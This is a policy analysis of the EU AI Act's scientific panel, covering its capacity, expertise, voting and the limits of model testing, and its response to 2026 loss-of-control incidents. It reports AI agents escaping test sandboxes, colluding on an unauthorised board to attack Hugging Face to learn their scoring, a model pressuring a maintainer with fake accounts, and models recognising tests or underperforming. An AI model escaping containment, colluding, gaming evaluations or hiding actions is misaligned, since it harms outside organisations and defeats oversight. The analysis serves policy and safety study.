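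The companies took part voluntarily. METR acknowledges that any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that all of them could remove private information from the published report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The Commission could avoid this dependence only if the Act gives it a right of access.

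### The AI Office's own testers

The panel depends heavily on the AI Office, so it matters how much the Office itself can examine. Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July 2026. Other counts are slightly higher. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as telling the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These small differences may reflect only departures, vacancies or who did the counting.

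These staff have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and whatever else a model might do. Even with the extra posts expected in 2027, the evaluation and compliance units would have only about 111 people between them, going by the figures in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

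Outside contractors fill part of the gap. The Commission's tender for technical help was worth €9.08 million, split into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular dangers, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing models that act as agents. Under the tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors organise workshops on how each harm could come about, build tests that stay private to the Commission, and attack models on request to find their weaknesses. Keeping the tests private prevents companies from training their models on the questions.

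Under the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, will work for three years with partners that include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission has hired the testing company EquiStamp, the research group Epoch AI and METR for work on loss of control.

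The budget is about €1.5 million per lot, or €500,000 a year if every contract runs for three years. That will pay for a few specialists on each risk, but not for detailed tests of every new model from every large developer.

Some contractors also need the companies' cooperation for their other work. METR takes no funding from AI companies and says its contract with the AI Office provides a small part of its income, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate one of those models under Article 92, it would have to decide whether such ties were acceptable. A provider that expected an unfavourable result could object to METR's appointment and quote METR's own published account of its dependence on the companies.

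## Do the experts have the knowledge and methods to judge the risk?

The panel has plenty of expertise in testing AI models and in how people might lose control of them, but less in the weapons a model could help someone build. The limits of the science matter more than this gap. A test can give fairly strong evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but it can rarely show that the model can't, and it reveals little about how likely people are to be harmed.

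### Eight areas, sixty people

The European Commission's 2025 call for applications listed eight areas of expertise and required applicants to show expertise in at least one. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the 60 members cover all eight, but not equally. The table shows roughly how their expertise is spread, based on what some members are best known for.

| Area in the call | Some members who work on it | Coverage |
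|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | José Hernández-Orallo, Marius Hobbhahn, Hjalmar Wijk | Strong |
| Methods of risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Anna Katariina Wisakanto | Moderate |
| Technical safeguards | Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave, Mantas Mazeika | Strong |
| Misuse and harms from deployment | Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu (biology), Walter Quattrociocchi (misinformation), Michèle Finck (law) | Uneven |
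| Cyberattacks | Sahar Abdelnabi, Kamilė Lukošiūtė | Moderate |
| Security of AI companies | Vincent Lenders, Haralambos Mouratidis (both in cybersecurity generally) | Moderate |
| Emergent risks, such as deception | Yoshua Bengio, Hobbhahn, Charlotte Stix | Strong |
| Measuring computation | Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage (mainly on policy) | Thin |

A member may of course know more than their best-known work suggests.

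Loss of control is probably the best-covered risk. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Wijk and another member, Michael Chen, have worked at METR, whose tests measure how much AI agents can do on their own. Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has spent several years working on the dangers of advanced AI.

The panel seems to have much less expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pannu, of Johns Hopkins University, works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to *Biosecurity in an Age of AI* (2026), a seminar notice from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Nelson has also made a career in biosecurity. None of the 60 is well known for work on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is partly because the call put all these weapons in the same area as manipulation, discrimination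 and threats to public health, so the Commission could fill that area without appointing a chemist.

At the panel's November 2026 meeting, members discussed how to begin work on five subjects, according to the European Commission: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, these weapons, and loss of control. If members were split evenly, each subject would have 12, but it would be hard to find 12 who know much about weapons. The panel could still get evidence, because it can hold hearings with outside specialists and the AI Office has hired contractors in this field, but at least one member would need to know what to ask them.

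### Passports and expertise

Before the panel's members were appointed, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, worried in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would keep out the best people. He blamed the member states, which had to approve the Panel Regulation and each pressed for a seat. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have someone ready to deal with the most advanced models. He wanted independent testers, and people in their twenties and thirties who do technical work themselves, instead of generalists and retired professors.

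Malta and Cyprus each have a member. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three, the maximum, so the Commission could not have added a fourth German, however well qualified. Nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area can hold at most 12 of the 60 seats, and they hold 11. Those 11 members include both of the biosecurity specialists, a Canadian and an Australian. To add both an American chemist and a British nuclear physicist, the Commission would have to drop one of the 11.

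The limits are based on nationality, not place of work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, but they count as outsiders because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. A Swede in California, however, counts as European, which helped the Commission appoint several of the independent testers Zenner had asked for.

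The quotas have therefore probably done less damage than Zenner feared. The European Commission could also have departed from the national limits where they prevented "sufficiently comprehensive coverage" of the relevant expertise, as he urged it to do. A shortage of weapons experts seems like a good reason to use this exception when the current terms end in 2028.

### Evenings and weekends

The call does not specify hours, but it asks members to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on drafts. Most members have full-time jobs. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, and the AI Office must consider the panel's capacity before passing on these requests.

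Members work unpaid on alerts they start themselves. The Panel Regulation reimburses travel but provides no budget for experiments. For example, testing a model ten times on each of 500 tasks would cost €25,000 if each run cost €5, and the member would need a research grant or an employer to pay for it.

This will probably affect which dangers the panel notices. Members who test for loss of control in their day jobs will already have results, which they might turn into an alert in a few evenings. Investigating a suspicion about chemical weapons would require new experiments that nobody is paying for. If the panel never sends an alert about chemical weapons, that will be only weak evidence that models are safe in this respect.

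The AI Office could fix much of this by requesting a standing task for each major risk and paying a rapporteur and two contributors to follow the research and report regularly. The drawback is that the Office would be choosing who watches for the dangers it might have missed.

### What 31 votes are worth

An alert needs 31 votes, and a judge might take such a majority as strong scientific evidence. Whether the majority is strong evidence depends on how the members reached their views. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of the 60 members has a 60% chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, there is a more than 90% chance that at least 31 of them will recognise the danger.

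On a question about viruses, though, most members would sensibly follow the few colleagues who understand them. Suppose there are three specialists, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the other 57 members vote with the majority of the three. The panel will be right about 90% of the time. But if the specialists split two to one, the vote will be 59 to one, and an outsider won't be able to tell from it how much the specialists disagreed.

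Condorcet's result also works in reverse. If a common misconception leaves each member with only a 45% chance of being right, a majority will recognise the danger less than a fifth of the time. Adding members with the same misconception lowers that chance further.

A better method would be to have the specialists write down their estimates separately before anyone discusses them, then attach the estimates to the alert so the AI Office can see how much they differ.

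The Panel Regulation does not require the panel's rules of procedure to address dissent or uncertainty. Under Article 8, the rules must cover how members carry out their tasks, apply the principles on independence, openness and confidentiality, and vote. This list is open-ended, so the panel could add dissent and uncertainty. If the panel voted by silence procedure, the record would be even less informative, because nobody could tell a member who agreed with the draft from one who had not read it.

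### The same people elsewhere

Agreement from other expert bodies would strengthen an alert, but often by less than it seems. Bengio also sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and he chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group. The three groups therefore share a prominent member, and if they all warned of the same danger, they would probably have read most of the same studies.

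The AI Office's own sources also overlap with the panel. Pannu has advised the Office as a subject-matter expert, according to CISAC, so if the Office and the panel agreed about biology, their agreement might partly reflect one person's views. The Office's contractors include METR, where Wijk and Chen have worked, and FAR.AI, which Gleave co-founded.

Some overlap is unavoidable when so few people do this work, and it does not mean the experts are wrong. The weight of the second body's agreement depends on whether it had evidence of its own. A laboratory that repeated a test on the same model and got the same result would add more support than three committees that had read the first laboratory's paper.

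### Can and cannot

The science of testing AI models is young. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, noted that the tests had no set standards and described two kinds of weakness. One is that a result may be wrong even within the test. Rewording a question, changing the format or simply running the test again can substantially alter a model's score. Lukošiūtė, who now sits on the panel, found noisy results when she put a set of difficult science questions to a model ten times.

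A test result may also be accurate but misleading about conditions the test did not cover. Meta assessed the safety of its Llama 3 model partly by checking whether it would comply with harmful requests. But users could download the model and cheaply train away its safeguards, and the test did not cover how the model would behave afterwards.

Paskov and colleagues proposed a task force to set standards and suggested that the scientific panel could host it. Such standards are still needed. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research institute GovAI, evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A panel member with safety reports from three companies might be unable to tell which model was the most dangerous.

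Even a well-designed test is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. Breaking into a secure network once is enough to prove the ability, provided that the testers check that no human helped and that the network was set up properly. But a model may fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or bad luck, or because it is deliberately underperforming.

Statistics can account only for failures caused by bad luck. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 300 failures in a row only rule out rates above about 1%, and at that rate a criminal who tried 1,000 times would succeed about ten times on average.

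A provider cannot prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The panel can still send alerts, because members need only a reason for suspicion and do not have to certify that a model is safe. But since EU courts do not allow authorities to demand zero risk, somebody has to decide how many failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability are enough.

### The novices in the laboratory

The best way to find out whether a model helps people do something is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them carry out tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the steps for building a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had to rely on the internet.

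Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. An excellent score on biology exams therefore does not guarantee that a model will be an excellent laboratory assistant.

But the trial does not show that AI was no help. So few people finished that it would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the success rate. The AI group often did slightly better on individual tasks, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it helped a great deal.

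The models tested are also out of date. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and companies had released stronger models before the results came out in February 2026. A panel member could cite the trial against an alarming claim about the models it covered, but it would be weak grounds for dismissing concerns about a model released in 2027. The trial also does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who may be the more dangerous user.

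### Tests that models outgrow

Software is easier to test than laboratory work, but even there measurement is falling behind. METR compares models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

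Models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR has tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score shows only that it is at least that good, and two models with the same score may differ a lot. Testers then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and check. A skilled person needs more than three working days to produce one human result for comparison on a 27-hour task. Much important research also has no answer that a computer can mark.

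The AI Act's procedure is slow compared with this pace. In the earlier example of a cyberattack alert, ten months passed between the first draft and a binding commitment from the company. At METR's rate of doubling, the time horizon of the best models would grow almost sevenfold in that time. The experts' assessment would still be correct for the model they tested, but the company and its rivals might by then be selling much more capable ones.

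### Models that notice the test

Testers also want to know what a model *would* do, not just what it *could* do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got unplanned evidence of this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

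The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when questioned separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model whether an action is harmful is evidently a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

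Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test but attacks in 10% of runs when it does not. If it recognises four out of five tests, testers will see attacks in only 2% of runs, although the expected rate in real use is 10%.

This may not be the whole explanation. The newer models may be better behaved, and a model that writes "this is a test" may not be acting on that belief. But the panel cannot tell from a low attack rate alone whether a model is safe or has noticed that it is being tested. It should treat such a result with more caution than a failure to solve a coding problem, especially if its members have only the model's answers to go on. The Commission has a similar concern and, according to Uuk, has asked for information about reports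 that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### From ability to harm

Even a perfect test of what a model can do would leave the probability of harm largely unknown. Suppose a model triples a lone attacker's chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. If ten people try each year, the model will cause one extra attack every 50 years on average. If one person tries every ten years, it will cause one every 5,000 years.

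A trial like the one with the novices could in principle measure the tripling, but not the number of people who want to start an epidemic. The eight areas in the Commission's call do not include the study of terrorists or criminals. The call did ask for forecasters and experts in modelling risk, who can at least show how the answer depends on each guess, though they cannot turn the guesses into measurements.

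The experts in *Pfizer* had an easier job in this respect because they could look up how many bacteria in French hospitals still responded to the human drugs after more than twenty years of antibiotic use on farms. AI models, most of which are on the market for a year or two before better ones replace them, have no comparable record.

### How sure is sure enough?

If the panel's specialists agreed on a 10% chance that a model would give a novice serious help with a pathogen, they would still have to decide whether that was enough to vote for an alert. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Any conclusion from incomplete evidence may be wrong, so how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where he argued that we should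 want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose a false alert would cost €10 million in testing, staff time and the provider's lost sales, while a missed danger would cost €190 million. If the chance of danger is 10%, sending an alert has an expected cost of €9 million, since there is a 90% chance of wasting the €10 million. Not sending one has an expected cost of €19 million. At these costs, the panel should send an alert whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

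If a missed danger would cost only €30 million, the expected cost of silence would fall to €3 million on the same evidence, and the panel should wait to issue an alert until the chance of danger is above 25%.

Both calculations assume that an alert always prevents the harm. If the AI Office acted in time in only half of cases, the 5% threshold would rise to about 9.5%. A false alert may also do more damage than the first calculation assumes, because the Office might stop taking the panel seriously after several of them.

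One reply is that the experts should not make this choice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who have to act decide what to do. This fits with *Pfizer*, which left the acceptable level of risk to the political authorities. The Commission may also need different levels of certainty for different steps. For example, a reported probability of 10% could justify testing a model but not withdrawing it.

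Rudner had anticipated this. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted that the evidence for that figure is good enough, and could be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using a study in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the years, three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and reported different numbers of tumours. Some of the slides were borderline, and a pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer will call more of them malignant.

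AI testers face borderline cases as well. For example, they may have to decide whether an attack succeeded if the model got into a network but crashed it before taking anything. Testers who are afraid of missing a danger might count nine successes out of 20 where others count seven. Officials who see only the final percentage would not know that it depended on the testers' judgment.

Jeffrey's advice is still the right aim for a full scientific opinion, where the panel can give a range of probabilities and leave the decision to the Commission. Members cannot follow it completely for an alert, because each of them has to vote. But the AI Act gives them a threshold. It requires only "reason to suspect" a risk, which implies that they should worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. They can also count borderline cases both ways and put both totals in the alert, so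 that the AI Office can see whether the difference matters.

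## What did the panel do about the 2026 loss-of-control incidents?

The scientific panel discussed the incidents with the Commission at a special meeting in October 2026, warned of wider problems at the leading AI companies, and contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. No public record shows that the panel issued a qualified alert. The public evidence would probably have supported an alert about OpenAI's model. But the Commission was already asking questions, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

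### The break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

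Anthropic reported at the end of July that one of its recent models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

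### What the Commission did, by date

On 31 July senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission could not yet compel developers to do so, because its enforcement powers began two days later.

The Commission first sent requests for information in August, and more than 30 companies received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission asked the most advanced providers whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. It also asked about outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

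On 9 October the panel held its special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology. The European Commission lists three subjects: the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, gives some idea of the panel's advice. The experts said leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported, and said more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

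The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Until then the Commission had not named any recipient. According to Inside IT, Virkkunen told reporters that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, and that companies' warnings about human extinction might be part of their marketing.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. It is unclear whether Euronews meant the August requests or new ones.

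After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests about the incidents. The European Commission says OpenAI and Anthropic had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Asking for every instance is consistent with the panel's worry about unreported incidents, but the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel or whether its members will see the answers. The Commission's notice names only those two companies, although Google had disclosed a similar incident three weeks before the meeting.

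The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. That afternoon it was still deciding the scope of its initial work in five areas, including loss of control.

### No alert on the public record

Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions a qualified alert. The account says that alerting the Commission to systemic risks is part of the panel's job, so it would have been a natural place to mention one.

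This does not prove that the panel never sent an alert, because the rules do not clearly require anyone to publish one. The AI Office would have had to inform the AI Board before taking measures in response to an alert. The Board met on 18 November and heard from the panel's leaders, but Uuk's summary of that meeting does not mention an alert either. An alert that the AI Office had closed without action would be even harder to detect.

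The panel's advice on 9 October was a warning, but it does not appear to have been a qualified alert. According to Euronews, the advice concerned the whole industry rather than a particular model, and there is no sign that the panel voted on it. Without a formal alert, the AI Office did not have to decide anything within two weeks.

### Why the panel may have held back

The Commission's AI Office had been using its powers since August, and an alert would have forced it only to decide whether to use them. If the panel had voted at the special meeting for an alert about OpenAI's model, the AI Office could have met its obligation by sending OpenAI much the same questions that it sent anyway. Members who wanted answers may have thought it more useful to help write the questions.

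The panel was also new. The Commission had appointed its members on 1 June, weeks before the break-in, and an alert needs 31 votes from people who mostly had not worked together. By early November, the Commission's page on the panel still showed no rules of procedure. But members can prepare an alert at any time, and some of them test models for loss of control in their regular jobs, so inexperience explains the panel's silence in August better than it does in November.

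Doubt about whether the Act covers models in testing may also have mattered. If it does not, an alert about such a model might have no legal effect, and the panel's first alert could have ended in an embarrassing argument over jurisdiction.

If there was no alert, the Commission has not explained why. The published facts fit all of these explanations, and more than one may be true.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

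The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities, according to Bot Mutiny. He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had been "put into service" by escaping from a test. Under the Act, a company puts a product into service by supplying it for use, and OpenAI did not choose to supply anything to Hugging Face.

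An anonymous Commission official accepted part of this. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why somebody should regulate escapes, but not why this Act does. If a virus escaped from a drug company's laboratory, people would expect the authorities to respond, but probably not under the law on selling medicines.

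The Commission gave a better argument to Tech Policy Press, which published Soares' article. It said that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. On this reading, a company that sells a model is also responsible for how it contained the model before the sale. The Commission could then investigate the test without claiming that the escape itself had put the model on the market.

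That argument is weaker for a model the company never sells. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act. Stan (2026) also writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He considers the Act product legislation, which is also the basis of Scannell's objection.

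The Commission therefore seems to have a good case if the company later sold the escaped model in the EU, and a much more doubtful one if it did not.

The panel could have avoided some of this difficulty by writing an alert about a related model that the company had already released. The escape would then have been evidence about how the company trains its models and what they might do. This approach has some support in case law, because in *Alpharma* the Court of First Instance let the EU institutions use evidence about similar antibiotics. The panel would have had to explain why the released model was likely to share the problem, for example because the company had trained both models the same way.

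### Would the evidence have supported an alert?

Leaving aside the dispute over testing, the public evidence can be compared with each element of an alert under Article 90.

| Element | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | Met if the panel could name the model behind the agents | Met if the panel could name the model |
| "Reason to suspect" a risk | Clearly met: OpenAI acknowledged the break-in and METR investigated it | Met: Anthropic acknowledged the incidents |
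| A "concrete identifiable" risk | Met: agents attack outside organisations without permission | Met, for the same reason |
| Risk "at Union level" | Probably met: the incident affected customers in the EU | Uncertain: the Commission was still asking whether the EU was affected |
| Reasons, facts and the provider's point of contact | Available | Available, though with less outside evidence |

The case for a Union-level risk is stronger for OpenAI because Hugging Face operates worldwide and, according to Bot Mutiny, the incident affected some of its customers in the EU. Anthropic's model reached three organisations, but the public reports do not say whether any were European. The panel could still have argued that a model able to break into organisations elsewhere could do the same in Europe, since Article 90 concerns risk and does not require harm to have already happened there.

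A provider's best answer to an alert would be that the danger had passed. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can say they have fixed the problem or replaced the model. If OpenAI had shut the model down in August, an alert about it in October would have served little purpose. The Commission was trying to find out, among other things, whether OpenAI's changes had worked.

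The provider could also blame its test environment. An alert requires a risk from the model, so if agents escaped through a flaw in the company's security, fixing that flaw might be enough. But METR's findings concern the agents' behaviour as well as the security flaw, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody appears to have authorised. That behaviour is a reasonable basis for suspecting that the model itself poses a risk.

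The panel could therefore have justified an alert about OpenAI's model soon after METR published its findings in August, without seeing any confidential documents. An alert about Anthropic's model would have been defensible but supported by less evidence. The Commission could not have learned from either alert how likely another break-in was or how much damage it might do.

The panel can also issue an alert because a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but such an alert would have added little if the company had already notified the Commission that its model qualified.

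### The United Nations panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which is separate from the EU's, published an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in two months after it happened. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel informs governments but does not tell them what to do, and it has no power over companies.

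*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September 2026, summarises the brief. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's, said people can lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, can pursue that goal, and runs somewhere that lets it do so. He said all three conditions had occurred together in a real system.

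The brief's immediate lesson from this is that OpenAI's evaluation lacked basic cybersecurity precautions. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better cybersecurity would deal with the first problem, but it might not contain a more capable agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI agents.

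The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable either. It also looks at practices that aviation and medicine already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

The brief would help the Commission defend a precautionary measure, because it is a published expert account of how the harm occurs. In *Alpharma*, the Court accepted reports from international bodies as evidence. But the brief appears closer to hazard identification than to a complete risk assessment, and the UN panel released it unedited. The Commission would still need evidence about the model it wanted to restrict and the likely harm in Europe. A provider would also point out that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel.

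The UN experts could publish more easily because their findings did not start a procedure against OpenAI. They did not need to decide whether EU law covered the model or whether the risk reached the Union level. They could also discuss agents, which are models combined with the tools and software that let them act, whereas an alert must concern a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks the problem for governments is moving from models to agents.

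The EU panel could have written a similar document on its own initiative and had it published as an opinion. The opinion could have discussed how agents escape from tests without blaming a particular model. It would also have given the public the experts' reasons, which a short news summary of a private meeting cannot do.

### Are the existing rules enough?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about this, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has also called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the challenges of AI agents. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless promised to bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of development, which suggests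 she saw some use in going beyond enforcement.

Many critics think the problem is how the Commission uses the law. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office can already test models, require safeguards and have dangerous models withdrawn. He wants the Commission to give the office the political support, money and expertise to do so. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. In their November open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also argued that the Commission should follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

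Pandit is more concerned with preventing future incidents. Withdrawing one model does not stop a company from making the same mistake with the next, so he suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the EU's code of practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He also wants regulators to explain what safeguards they might demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company fixes the problem.

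The Commission is right that it has wide powers over models on the market, but that does not show it will use them. The RubyGems incident is a useful test, because the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to send a report the Act required. The escape took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so a penalty may be difficult to impose. But the Commission would not need a scientific panel to establish that the report never arrived, and if it takes no action, providers will have less reason to expect firm action when the evidence is uncertain.
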